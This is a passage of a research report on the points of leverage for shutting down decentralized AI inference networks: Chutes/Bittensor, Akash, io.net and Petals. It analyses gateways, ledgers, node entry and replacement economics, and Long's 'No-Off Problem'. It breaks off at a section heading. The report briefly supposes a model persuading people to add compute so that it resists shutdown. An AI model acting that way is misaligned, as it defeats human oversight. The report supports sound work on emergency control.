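# Points of leverage for shutting down decentralized AI inference networks

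## How decentralized inference networks answer a request

A decentralized inference network runs artificial intelligence models for outside users on computers owned by many separate people and companies. Inference is the work a trained model does when it answers a prompt. Most people buy it from a firm with its own data centers. In a decentralized network, anyone whose machine meets published technical and financial conditions can add it without approval, which is called permissionless entry. Bittensor, Akash and io.net pay hardware owners in cryptocurrency. Petals, a research project from 2022, depends on volunteers.

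To stop such a network in an emergency, an authority or the network's own participants would have to find a person, organization or component that the service cannot run without. Where to look depends on the route a request takes from the user to a machine and back, which differs considerably among the four systems.

All four networks run open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and use. A node is a computer that runs such a model for the network. The three paying networks also rely on a ledger, or blockchain, a shared record of accounts and transactions that no single user can secretly rewrite. A token is a unit of currency on a ledger. Participants can lock up tokens as stake, and the size of the stake determines how much their votes or scores count. Emission is the flow of new tokens that a network creates and pays to participants. AI engineers also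 use "token" to mean a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and they measure a service's volume in these units. This report calls them "text tokens".

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes the roles in an open inference market. A requester submits a job, a gateway matches it to a machine and sends it there, a worker (the node) runs the model, an auditor checks some of the results, and a settler releases the payment after a waiting period. One operator may hold several of these roles at first and hand them over later. The market needs an auditor because checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it, whereas anyone can check a Bitcoin miner's work with almost none. A node owner who is paid by the job therefore has a motive to run a smaller, cheaper model and charge for the larger one. Volunteers have no such motive, which is one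 reason Petals could do without much of the machinery that paying networks need.

### Chutes, a service on Bittensor

Of the four, Chutes is the closest to an ordinary commercial AI service. The developer Rayon Labs runs it as subnet 64 on Bittensor, a blockchain that hosts many separate markets called subnets, each with its own task, scoring rules and token. Delphi Digital's *Decentralized Inference* (2026), an investor's survey of the field, says Chutes gives customers an API (an address to which programs send requests) in the same format as OpenAI's. A developer with software written for OpenAI can switch by changing the address.

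The user's program sends the prompt and an account key to Chutes' API, which is the gateway. The API checks the account, applies usage limits and forwards the prompt over an encrypted connection to a machine that has the model loaded on its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The machine runs the model and returns the answer through the API, which counts the text tokens and bills the account. According to Chutes, the model server on the machine accepts only calls that Chutes' own validator has signed.

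Agar, in *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which Chutes published in March 2026, lays out a stricter version of the same trip:

1. The user's program asks the API for machines that can serve the model. It gets up to five, each with a public encryption key and a batch of ten single-use codes.
2. The program encrypts the prompt for one of those machines and sends it to the API along with one code.
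3. The API checks that the code is unused and belongs to that machine, deletes it, and forwards the prompt, which it cannot read.
4. A sealed-off area of the machine's hardware decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply.
5. The reply returns through the API. The number of text tokens stays readable, so that Chutes can bill for them.

Even when the gateway can't read a prompt, it still has to forward it. Chutes' *Private AI Inference* describes hiding prompts from the gateway as an option for eligible machines, not the default for all requests.

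Before a node can serve requests, its operator, whom Bittensor calls a miner, registers on subnet 64 with a transaction on the ledger. Chutes tells miners to set up one ordinary server for coordination and as many GPU servers as they like. Each GPU must then complete a series of matrix multiplications that needs 95% of its memory, to show that it is the model its owner claims. The coordinating server stays connected to the validator's API to receive updates on which applications need machines. Chutes bases each miner's reward on the computing time the miner supplied over the previous seven days.

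Nothing in the answering of a request touches Bittensor's ledger. The ledger comes in when a miner registers and when the network pays.

Bittensor pays participants in newly issued TAO, its main token. Its *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* gives the rate of issue, called emission, as 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 TAO a day. Within each subnet, 18% goes to the subnet owner, who created the market and set its rules, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the scoring validators, who grade the miners' work. Across the whole network, subnet owners together receive 648 TAO a day, miners 1,476, and scoring validators 1,476.

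Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the formula for dividing the miners' part of the rewards. Every scoring validator submits a weight for each miner it has evaluated. For each miner, the ledger's software finds the highest weight supported by validators with at least half of the stake and lowers any higher weight to that level. It then multiplies each resulting weight by the validator's stake and adds up the products. Each miner's pay is proportional to its sum.

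Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Validators with 60% of the stake support a weight of at least 0.3, but only 25% of the stake supports 0.9, so the formula cuts the 0.9 to 0.3. The miner's total is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26, instead of 0.41 without the cut. The third validator also loses earnings, because validators earn more when their weights are close to the consensus. The formula only determines who earns, and the gateway chooses which node answers a given prompt.

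### Akash and io.net, which rent out the machine

Akash and io.net find computers for customers to rent. The customer picks the open-weight model and the software that runs it, and sets up an inference service on the rented hardware.

On Akash, customers rent computing power through the ledger, and Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the process. The customer writes a file that specifies the software, the chips and memory it needs, and the highest acceptable price. They submit this to the ledger with a deposit of at least about 5 ACT. Each ACT is a credit worth roughly one US dollar, which customers get with a credit card or by destroying some of Akash's token, AKT. The ledger opens an order, which lasts about five minutes. Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview* explains that node operators, whom Akash calls providers, run software that watches for new orders, checks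 each one against their free machines, calculates a price and posts a bid. Bids usually arrive within two minutes. The customer accepts one, and the ledger records a lease.

The customer then sends the detailed instructions, called the manifest, straight to the provider, bypassing the ledger. Akash Network's *Manifest Service* gives a default limit of five minutes for this, after which the provider closes the lease. Once the manifest arrives, the provider downloads the software and starts it, typically in 30 to 60 seconds. From then on, users send prompts to the provider's server and receive answers directly from it, without either passing through the ledger.

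Akash's ledger pays the provider a little of the customer's deposit with every new block, about every six seconds. At the documentation's example price of 0.01 ACT per block, a machine costs 6 ACT an hour, or 144 a day. If the deposit runs out, the lease ends and the software stops at once. Bittensor's ledger instead rewards nodes for work they have already done.

Akash Network's *Deploy with akt* describes two ways for customers to get access. They can sign transactions with their own key, or they can avoid managing keys and tokens by using Console, a hosted service that does the ledger work and draws on a prepaid balance. Console controls access at the start, but it doesn't control the prompts and answers that follow.

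io.net keeps the marketplace on its own website. Its guide *Start using IO Cloud* has the customer log in with a Google, Apple or GitHub account or a one-time password by email. The customer then buys IO Credits, either by credit card or with cryptocurrency on Solana, a general-purpose blockchain that io.net uses but does not run. Next they choose a type of GPU, a location, and either a virtual machine, which behaves like a complete rented computer, or a container, which holds a single packaged program. For anything more elaborate, such as a group of machines that work together, they email the sales team. The company then supplies machines from its pool of workers, as it calls its nodes, and the customer loads a model and starts sending prompts.

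An older guide, *Deploy Ray Cluster*, shows that io.net chose the master node, the machine that hands out tasks to the others, even when customers could order groups of machines for themselves. io.net picked each group's master node from data centers it considered reliable and secure, but the workers could belong to anyone. io.net now sets up these groups for customers as a managed service.

The ledger plays a small role in io.net. Solana processes customers' cryptocurrency payments and the rewards, paid in io.net's own token, IO, that go to the owners of workers. A customer who pays by card can log in and run a model without making a ledger transaction.

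### Petals, which divides one model among volunteers

Chutes, Akash and io.net generally place a complete model on one operator's hardware. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) was designed for models too large for any one user's hardware. It aimed to let researchers without a data center use BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual precision, BLOOM takes up 352 GB of GPU memory, which would fill 44 consumer cards with 8 GB each. Halving the precision of the parameters reduced this to 22 cards and barely changed accuracy on three standard tests.

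A language model is a stack of layers that process a prompt one after another, so different computers can run different layers. Each volunteer's server loads a block of consecutive layers and lists them in a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the participants' machines with no central copy. The user's program, called the client, checks the directory, measures the delay to nearby servers and looks for the fastest chain of servers that covers every layer.

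The client runs on the user's computer, where it converts the prompt into lists of numbers and sends them to the first server in the chain. That server runs its layers of the model, and the output, called activations, becomes the input for the next server. After the last layer, the client uses the result to work out the next text token, and the process repeats for each further token. If a server drops out midway, the client finds a replacement and continues.

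This network has no ledger, no payment and no one who grades the work. It also has no compulsory gateway. Borzunov and colleagues put up a chat website as a demonstration, but anyone could run the client and reach the servers directly.

The chain slowed inference because each text token required a full pass through it. On 14 servers in homes and university labs across Europe and North America, Borzunov and colleagues measured about 0.8 text tokens per second, while three data center GPUs on a fast local connection reached 1.7. The main alternative for someone with a single GPU was to keep the model in ordinary memory and copy layers to the GPU as needed, which could produce at most 0.18 tokens per second.

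Running a model split over the internet has since become much faster. Newer systems use a small model to guess several text tokens ahead and have the large model check all the guesses in one pass, so one trip down the chain can yield several text tokens. Delphi Digital reports a 2026 demonstration by the project c0mpute, in which seven GPUs in six US states ran a model with 744 billion parameters at about 30 text tokens per second. The demonstration did not test how the system handles many users at once. Still, it means a very large model no longer needs one owner with a room full of hardware.

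Petals looks abandoned. At its peak it had more than 800 active nodes, according to *SwarmHarness* (2026), which proposes a network with the incentives Petals lacked. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to the Petals code to 7 September 2024. SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop* rated the project inactive in May 2026, with no bug reports or proposed changes in the previous month. The public swarm, the open pool of volunteers' servers, may still answer requests, since the software can run without updates, but this is unconfirmed. The swarm can generate text only if the remaining servers together hold every layer of the model.

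### Who holds which role

Chain validators, core developers and token holders matter to these networks but never handle prompts. Chain validators run the machines that add new blocks to a ledger. They are separate from scoring validators, who grade nodes, although Bittensor's documentation calls both activities validation. According to Bittensor, a nonprofit called the Opentensor Foundation did all of its chain validation as of January 2026. Core developers write the software that everyone else runs. The Foundation's engineers write most of the software for Bittensor's ledger, and a startup, Latent Holdings, develops the tools that miners and validators use to interact with it. Token holders own the currency and can stake it. On Bittensor, staking with a scoring validator gives that validator more weight.

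| Role | Bittensor and Chutes | Akash | io.net | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node operator | Miners | Providers | Owners of workers | Volunteers |
| Scoring validator | Yes, with pay from emission | None; customers choose among bids | None; io.net tests the machines | None |
| Chain validator | Opentensor Foundation (January 2026) | Akash's own | Solana's | None |
| Subnet owner | Rayon Labs, for subnet 64 | None | None | None |
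| Core developer | Opentensor Foundation, Latent Holdings; Rayon Labs for Chutes | Akash's developers | io.net | The research team and outside contributors |
| Token holder | TAO and subnet tokens | AKT | IO | None |

Chutes is less dispersed than the separate rows suggest, because one team owns the subnet, runs the gateway and operates the validator that miners connect to by default. Other validators could in principle do the validation themselves, but Chutes describes that as extremely complex and expensive and hopes that most will delegate it. Delphi Digital breaks a decentralized inference request into ten steps and suggests that investors ask "which of these ten steps is actually decentralized?" For Chutes, it is chiefly the middle step, in which a stranger's GPU runs the model. The company wants this to change, and Khan (2026), in *Last Week in Chutes*, describes a planned federation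 in which Chutes would be only "one service provider on the network" among several in different countries.

### How large the networks are

Most figures for the size of these networks come from the networks themselves, and those for Chutes appear to conflict. The highest is roughly 160 billion text tokens in a single day. Jon Durbin, a Chutes developer, gave this figure for an earlier time when GPUs were cheap, in an update that TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes' Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* covered in May 2026. TAO Daily's *Chutes Breaks $1 Million Revenue Barrier* reports that Chutes handled 4.3 trillion text tokens in August 2025, or about 139 billion a day, so a peak of 160 billion around then is believable.

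Lower figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to competing inference services and publishes how much each one handles. TAO Daily's *Chutes AI Emerges as Top Open Source Inference Provider on OpenRouter*, an undated article from before OpenRouter credited Chutes with protected hardware, cites OpenRouter data showing a little over 40 billion a day. TAO Daily's list of milestones puts Chutes at the top of OpenRouter in October 2025 with 100 billion a day, which may be OpenRouter's count or Chutes' own total. Much of the gap arises because OpenRouter counts only the traffic it passes on, while customers can also call Chutes directly.

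All of these numbers are old, and the network has since shrunk. Durbin reported that by May 2026 Chutes had lost about two-thirds of its December GPU inventory as hardware became scarce and expensive. Its volume had also fallen, though revenue held up, and he planned to drop unprofitable models. Unofficial copies of OpenRouter's *Chutes* page show 12 models in June 2026, and a later copy shows 6 in September. Those copies are weak evidence, and they cover only what Chutes sells through OpenRouter. Chutes was still operating, since it added a new model from Meta in August and its *Private inference* page refers to a live catalog as of 8 November 2026.

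Even at its peak, Chutes was a small part of the market. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models at 3 trillion text tokens a day on OpenRouter alone in mid-2026, nearly 19 times Chutes' daily record.

Reliable late-2026 counts of active GPUs on Akash and io.net are hard to find. A count of models would mean little for either network because customers load whatever they choose onto the machines they rent. In a mid-2026 survey, Delphi Digital listed Inference.net, another decentralized network, at 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs but warned that such figures are largely self-reported. Darkbloom, which runs models on idle Mac computers, had peaked at about 250 nodes.

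## Open node entry and the claim that no one can switch the network off

A decentralized inference network can stop in four ways: users get no answers, nodes get no pay, the ledger records no transactions, or new nodes cannot join. Any of these can be called a shutdown, but strictly speaking only the first is a halt, and the other three can happen without users noticing.

If payments stop, the effect depends on how node operators react. A Chutes miner who no longer earns tokens still has a working server and a connection to the gateway, and can keep answering prompts for as long as they are willing to cover the cost. If the ledger stops, the network can't do anything that requires a new transaction. Akash customers could not open an order or accept a bid, but a model already running on a provider's machine should keep answering, since prompts don't pass through the ledger. An io.net customer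 who pays by card might see no change for some time, though the machines' owners would be waiting for their tokens.

Closing the network to new nodes has no effect until existing nodes drop out and cannot be replaced. A network that loses 2% of its nodes each day would then shrink to half its size in about five weeks.

### How to measure a lever

A lever is any person, organization or component whose action or removal would reduce or stop the service. Its usefulness in an emergency depends first on who holds it, since a single company can act on one decision while thousands of token holders have to organize a vote. It also depends on speed, because some levers work in seconds and others take months to wear operators down. A lever can stop anything from one node's work to the whole service. How long the stop lasts depends mostly on what replaces the lost part and how soon.

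The simplest lever is unplugging a server. In a network of 100 servers that share the work equally, an operator who unplugs their server immediately stops 1% of the service. If the other 99 have spare capacity, the gateway can send them the missing server's prompts within seconds, and users may never notice. If operators unplug 60 servers on the same day, the other 40 probably can't absorb the work, and the service then has to wait for new machines.

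### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that no one can stop such a network runs as follows:

1. Anyone who meets the published conditions may add a node.
2. When nodes disappear, others take their place.
3. The network has no other part that it cannot do without.
4. Therefore no one can halt the network.

Replacing nodes takes time, so even if the premises are all true, they show only that no one can switch the network off for long. A shutdown could still last a week, which would be enough in some emergencies.

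Some engineers set out to make the premises true. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, propose a network that any independent operator can join without central admission or prior trust. The draft also calls for no role to belong to a fixed or privileged set of operators, which amounts to requiring the third premise. It leaves the detailed protocols to other documents. Even in this design, participants must lock up stake to enter, and they lose it if they misbehave.

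### Long's No-Off Problem

The machine learning researcher Alexander Long named this difficulty the "No-Off Problem". His 2024 paper, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, describes a scheme in which many paid participants train one large model together over the internet. Each receives a share of ownership in proportion to the computing power they contribute. The participants then run the model jointly, and users pay for access.

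With an ordinary AI service, a small number of people can cut the power to the servers or isolate the data center. In Long's scheme the model keeps running as long as the machines still online can hold it. To stop it, participants would have to withdraw their computers within a short time of one another, and people outside the network would have to decline to replace them. The more the model earns, the less participants will want to withdraw. Long also considers a worse case, in which a model capable of influencing people persuades some of them to add more computers.

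Long writes that all participants must agree to withdraw, but his own description implies that fewer withdrawals would be enough. The model stops once the remaining machines cannot hold a complete copy, and how many must leave depends on how the network stores it. On Chutes, a single miner's hardware usually holds a whole model, so one remaining miner can keep some service going. In a network that splits the model into stages, service ends when the last copy of any one stage is lost.

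Suppose a model is split into 20 stages, each stage runs on five of 100 nodes, and every node has a 50% chance of dropping out on the same day. A given stage loses all five copies with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance that at least one of the 20 stages is lost, which would stop the model, is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰, or about 47%. If each node held a complete model instead, about half of the capacity would almost certainly keep running. The loss has to be sudden to stop the model, since a surviving copy of a stage can supply new ones.

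Long points out that open entry may also let outsiders stop a model during training. If the protocol only spot-checks contributions, people who consider the training run dangerous could join it and spoil it, at great expense to themselves. Near-perfect checking would prevent this, and he thinks the only remaining option might then be to disrupt the physical communication network. Sabotage by joining doesn't work on a finished model, because a node that only answers prompts can give a user a bad answer but can't alter the weights on other machines.

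#### Why he thinks decentralization still lowers risk

Long calls the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of his scheme, but concludes that the scheme would still reduce the total risk from advanced AI. A handful of companies now decide how the most capable models behave, and he expects those models to shape, among other things, how students see the world. Shared ownership would spread that influence and give smaller countries a share. He expects AI companies to race less, because by cooperating they could use a larger model than any could train alone. Anyone could read the training data and methods, which in his view removes the danger of hidden behavior. If no one can take the weights out of the network, removing the safeguards would require the consent of other participants.

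Much of this depends on whether a paid network can gather more computing power than a large company. Long cites Bitcoin as evidence that it can. He estimates that Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 top-end chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. The largest volunteer effort, Folding@home, peaked in 2020 at only 1.2 exaFLOPS (a measure of calculations per second), compared with roughly 350 exaFLOPS for Meta's chips.

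The comparison shows that payment attracts hardware. But Bitcoin machines each work alone on a simple puzzle, while machines that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than centralized training. Long's company, Pluralis, has made progress since he wrote, but its *What is Agora?* lists its largest run, in September 2026, at 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of BLOOM, the model Petals was serving in 2022.

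Long also has money at stake as the founder and chief executive of Pluralis Research, which wants to build the kind of network he describes. Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*, reports that the investors received equity and a right to the company's cryptocurrency if it launches one. Long's stake is a reason for caution about his claim that decentralization makes AI safer on the whole, but it gives him no obvious motive to invent the No-Off Problem, which is awkward for a founder to publish about his own product.

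#### Public weights change the problem

Long's scheme pays the people who train a model only if the weights stay inside the network. Otherwise someone could copy the finished model, run it more cheaply in a data center and leave them with nothing. In 2024 Long deferred the question of how to keep the weights there. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, which splits a model into stages and gives each node only one. A dishonest participant could still leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage, so the network keeps changing the stages to make old and new pieces incompatible.

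In the simplest case, one stage ends by multiplying its result by a matrix V, and the next stage begins by multiplying by a matrix U. At regular intervals, the two nodes share a random invertible matrix T. One replaces V with VT, the other replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. Since VT × T⁻¹U = VU, the model's answers stay the same. But a thief who copied V at noon and U at 12:05 couldn't use them together without the product of all the matrices deleted in between.

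Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two small open-weight models, with almost no effect on their predictions. They estimated that making a change every 30 seconds would slow answers by about 3%. They also tried to repair mismatched pieces of a model with further training, which used at least 60% of the compute needed to train the model from scratch. They ran all of these tests on single machines, so the method's performance over the internet is unknown.

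The method weakens one of Long's arguments from 2024. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the method prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety tests. They warn that it could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". Publishing the training data does not make up for being unable to inspect the weights, since a model can learn behavior that nobody would predict from reading its data.

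Chutes, Akash, io.net and Petals run models whose weights are already public, so halting these networks would not eliminate the models. Halting Chutes would cut off its customers, but they could take the same model to another company or run it on their own hardware. By contrast, if a network with unextractable weights lost every copy of one stage at once, the model would be gone, because nobody outside the network has a complete copy. Anyone can also test an open-weight model for dangerous behavior and remove its safeguards, so the shared control that Long hopes for does not apply to it.

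Operators also have different reasons to stay. In Long's scheme, participants own shares in a model that earns money only inside the network, so they lose their investment if they leave. A Chutes miner owns or rents general-purpose GPUs and can quickly switch them to other work. Open-weight networks should therefore lose nodes more easily when pay falls, although the models are much harder to get rid of.

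### How open entry is in practice

#### Bittensor's slots and deposits

On Bittensor, a miner has to buy a slot. According to Bittensor's *Mining*, each subnet has 256 slots by default, and its owner can reduce the number to as few as 64. Scoring validators can hold up to 64 of the 256, which leaves miners 192 plus any that validators don't use. Most subnets have only 5 to 15 validators, according to Taostats' *Subnet Architecture*, an older guide. When the slots are full, each newcomer replaces whoever earns the least. New arrivals normally have 4,096 blocks, or about 13.7 hours, to start earning before they can be replaced.

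Price now controls access to the slots. Bittensor's *Announcements and Developments* describes an April 2026 change that removed both the option of winning a slot by solving a computing puzzle and the limits on how many miners could register in a given period. According to Bittensor's *Registration burn*, the default price rises by 26% with each registration and halves every 360 blocks (72 minutes), staying between 0.0005 and 100 TAO.

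These settings can delay a mass replacement of a subnet's miners by days or make it expensive, but they don't prevent it. Three registrations in a row double the price (1.26³ ≈ 2), and 72 minutes without one bring it back down. At three newcomers every 72 minutes, 192 new miners could register in a little over three days. If the price started at 1 TAO, they would pay about 246 TAO in total. If all 192 joined at once, the price would hit the ceiling after about 20 registrations, and they would pay roughly 17,600 TAO.

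The slots also limit the number of accounts, but one account can have any number of machines behind it. Chutes tells miners to register only once and add servers to that account. If some miners were raided, the others could therefore expand without buying another slot. Bittensor may loosen the limit on accounts too, since its *Releases* lists a planned, optional scheme with a shared capacity of 16,000 slots.

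In July 2026 Bittensor added a deposit, which it calls collateral. Miners had previously lost the whole registration price when they joined, so a miner caught cheating had nothing further to lose and could buy another slot. *The V437 Upgrade* (Bittensor, 2026) describes how a subnet owner can now lock part of the price and return it as the miner earns. The locked share is zero by default, and the owner can raise it to at most 95%.

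Bittensor's *Registration collateral* gives the example of a miner who pays 10 TAO to register. The miner loses 1 TAO, and the other 9 (90%) are locked as a deposit. Each TAO the miner earns releases 0.2 TAO of the deposit, so the miner has to earn 45 TAO to recover all of it. If scoring validators decide that the miner is cheating and stop grading them, the earnings end and the rest of the deposit stays locked.

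In an emergency, a miner who switches off for good at an authority's request loses whatever part of the deposit is still locked, because earning is the only way to get it back. Bittensor describes an orderly exit for a marketplace that rents out GPUs, in which the miner takes no new customers and recovers the deposit while finishing existing jobs. In its example, this takes about 25 payment rounds of 72 minutes, or 30 hours. A miner who switches off a rented machine sooner forfeits the remainder unless they come back and earn it.

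Individual subnets add hardware requirements. Chutes requires a complete physical or virtual machine with its own fixed internet address and about as much RAM as GPU memory, so a server with four 48 GB GPUs needs 192 GB of RAM. Few home computers meet these requirements, and Chutes' instructions are written for miners who rent servers from hosting companies, perhaps from several at once. Chutes' gateway can also refuse machines that the company has not approved, even if they are registered on the ledger.

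#### Akash's audits

Akash lets a provider join without an inspection. Akash explains that customers can choose to accept bids only from providers whose claims a particular auditor has checked. For its official audit, Akash asks for at least 64 processor cores, 128 GiB of memory and an internet connection of 500 megabits per second in each direction. The provider must also pass a benchmark that often takes about an hour, and a reviewer compares the results with what the provider advertises.

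Owners of smaller machines can join through a separate program called Homenode. The Windows version needs eight cores, 16 GB of memory and a suitable NVIDIA graphics card, such as an RTX 3090 or 4090, according to Akash's *Getting Started Guide*. A good gaming computer can meet these requirements.

A provider who wants the official audit has to publish an organization name, email address, country, city and hosting company on the ledger. Anyone who wanted to contact the larger providers in an emergency, or serve them with a court order, could start from those entries. Providers who skip the audit can still operate, but they lose any customer who insists on one. If most customers insisted on an audit, new unaudited providers could restore only a small part of the service after a raid on the audited ones.

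An Akash proposal would replace the single audit with five levels of trust. The lowest, called "permissionless", requires only a registration on the ledger and a server that responds. At the next level, a provider must run signed software and identify its operator. The three highest levels also require a bond, which the provider can lose for misrepresenting its hardware. Entry would stay open, but an anonymous newcomer would be visibly less trustworthy than an established provider.

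#### The fake GPUs on io.net

io.net had a costly lesson in open entry in April 2024. It was about to launch its token, and people expected to receive some in return for connecting GPUs. The company's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in one surge, as The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports. Shadid published his account after critics, among them the former pharmaceutical executive Martin Shkreli, questioned how much hardware the network really had.

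The published node counts had been far too high. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports a count of more than half a million nodes shortly before the post-mortem. Tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" nodes, but fakes had passed those tests too, and Shadid settled on about 12,000 real, active GPUs. That figure is the company's own, and outsiders had trouble checking it.

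io.net now tests devices every hour. According to its guide *What is Proof-of-Work?*, each device has to solve a computing puzzle and show that it has as much GPU memory as its owner claims. The test can occupy the machine for up to 15 minutes. A device that fails gets a public label saying so and may lose its rewards and its eligibility for hire.

The fakes added nothing to the service, so a large node count is poor evidence that a network could survive the loss of its real machines. The cleanup also showed that io.net decides which devices belong to its network. Its staff spent several days identifying and blocking the fakes, and some genuine suppliers were disconnected and had to reconnect. A company that can block fake devices can also block real ones, either by choice or under a court order.

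### A simple model of how many nodes come back

None of these gates would keep out a determined operator with money and good hardware for long, unless the company behind the network refused them. Whether such operators replace lost nodes depends on whether it pays. A simple formula captures the main forces:

N = (eP + R) / (c + qK)

N is the number of servers the network can support. The network pays out e tokens a day at a price of P dollars each, and customers pay a further R dollars a day. Running a server costs c dollars a day. Each day, an authority has a probability q of seizing any given server, and a seizure costs the operator K dollars.

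The formula follows from assuming that operators join as long as they expect a profit. If N servers divide the income equally, each receives (eP + R)/N a day. Each costs c to run and loses qK a day to seizures on average. New servers arrive while income exceeds the total cost, and some leave when it falls short, so N settles where income equals total cost. Bittensor's documentation uses similar reasoning when it says that the price of a slot settles at what a miner expects the slot to return.

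Suppose a network pays out 200 tokens a day at $250 each, has no customer revenue, and has servers that each cost $500 a day to run. The payout is worth $50,000 a day, which is enough to run 100 servers.

| Case | Income to share per day | Daily cost per server, including risk | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50,000 | $500 | 100 |
| Token price falls by 80% | $10,000 | $500 | 20 |
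| 1% daily chance of losing $250,000 | $50,000 | $3,000 | about 17 |
| 1% daily chance of losing $10,000 | $50,000 | $600 | about 83 |
| One raid removes 40 servers, with no further risk | $50,000 | $500 | 60, then back to 100 |

The raid fails because the network still pays out $50,000 a day. Each of the 60 remaining servers now earns $833 a day, including $333 in profit, which attracts new operators until there are 100 servers again. A larger raid would make joining even more profitable. This is the strongest argument that lost nodes come back, and it holds as long as operators don't expect another raid.

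With a lasting 1% chance of seizure per day, by contrast, a server survives for 100 days on average, and most operators decide that the pay isn't worth it. The authority can shrink the network from 100 servers to 17 without seizing 83 of them, because maintaining that risk takes about one seizure a day with 100 servers and one every six days with 17. But operators must believe that the seizures will continue, which is hard to arrange if the servers are in countries that won't cooperate.

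The loss from a seizure matters as much as its probability. An operator who owns a server full of data center GPUs might lose $250,000. One who rents from a hosting company would perhaps lose a deposit and some earnings. If that loss is $10,000, the same 1% risk removes only 17 servers out of 100. The hosting company bears the rest of the loss and may start refusing such customers, which would affect the network through c instead. Bittensor's collateral raises K, though an operator who returns with the same account gets credit for the amount still locked.

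A network with customer revenue loses a smaller share of its servers when the token price falls. If the same network also earned $25,000 a day from customers, it would start with 150 servers, and an 80% fall in the price would leave 70. It would lose 53% of its servers, compared with 80% if it were funded only by tokens.

The formula fits Bittensor best, because the miners' share of a subnet's emission doesn't shrink when some miners leave. Akash providers earn from the particular customers who rent their machines, so a lost provider's income does not automatically pass to the others. The formula doesn't apply to Petals, which has no tokens or revenue. It would give zero servers, yet Petals attracted hundreds of volunteers' machines.

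The formula's most serious omission is time. It gives the number of servers at which the network eventually settles, but not how long it takes to get there. An operator with idle GPUs could join within hours, but one who has to buy them may wait months when they are scarce, and the service runs at reduced capacity in the meantime. An authority that needs the network off for two weeks cares most about this delay, and may care little that the network eventually returns to 100 servers.

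A shortage also raises the cost of every server. If the daily cost doubles to $1,000, the example network can support only 50 servers and can't return to 100 after a raid. The GPU shortage in early 2026 shrank Chutes even though the subnet was still open to new miners.

Other simplifications bias the estimate in different directions. Owners who have already paid for their machines will keep them running as long as their earnings cover electricity and hosting, so an 80% fall in the token price would not remove 80 servers at once. But news of seizures could itself lower the token price, adding to the direct effect of the seizures. Some operators also fear prison more than the loss of a server, and a dollar figure for K captures that fear poorly.

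The formula also applies only if the rest of the network works. A new server restores service only if a gateway sends it prompts, and its owner stays only if someone grades the work, the ledger records the payment and an exchange will buy the tokens. If the gateway is down, users get no answers even if 100 profitable servers are online.

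## Websites, APIs and gateways

Users reach a network through a front end, such as a website, an app or an API address. A gateway is the server behind the front end that passes each request to a node. If a website closes, most users can get in another way, but losing the only gateway stops the service.

Chutes has several front ends but only one gateway, its API. According to Chutes, people can use a chat page, a search page or a dashboard, while developers' programs call the API directly. Closing the chat page would not affect those developers. But all inference requests go through the same API, so a failure there would cut off everyone, including customers who buy Chutes' service through OpenRouter. It could also affect other networks such as GenLayer, a blockchain project that tells its validators how to call models through Chutes so that they don't need their own GPUs.

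### If Chutes' gateway goes dark

Chutes describes a central validator and API server that checks miners' machines, authorizes what they run and relays users' prompts. It may consist of many physical machines, but one organization controls it. If it went offline, several things would happen:

1. New prompts fail. Users' programs get an error or no reply, and those that encrypt their prompts can't get the list of available machines.
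2. Answers in progress break off, because they return to the user through the API.
3. Nodes sit idle with their models still loaded. The model server on each node accepts connections only from inside the same machine, where Chutes' software passes on calls that the validator has signed. A user who knew the node's internet address still couldn't get an answer.
4. Nodes can't load other models. To launch one, a node needs a single-use token from the validator, then an encryption key that the validator sends after checking the machine's files and hardware.
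5. Nodes that restart can't return to service. On protected hardware, even the disk stays locked until a remote service has verified the machine and released the key.

Users would lose the service within seconds. The locked-out nodes would have to pass all the checks again before the network was back at full strength.

After an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects much of the web's traffic, Chutes argued that its own service had no single point of failure. Its reasoning, given in TAO Daily's *Why Decentralized Infrastructure Matters. Chutes Responds to Centralized Failures*, was that work moves automatically to healthy nodes when individual miners or whole regions fail. That fairly describes the nodes, but moving the work depends on the gateway.

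The people who run the gateway can also withdraw one model, close one customer's account or remove one miner while leaving the rest of the service running. They have less control over what customers ask, since the gateway can't read encrypted prompts. TAO Daily reported in May 2026 that Chutes was moving its whole service to the protected hardware that this encryption requires. An authority could still ask Chutes to cut off a dangerous model or a known customer, but it could not expect Chutes to find and block every encrypted prompt that asks for help with a cyberattack.

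### What a replacement gateway would need

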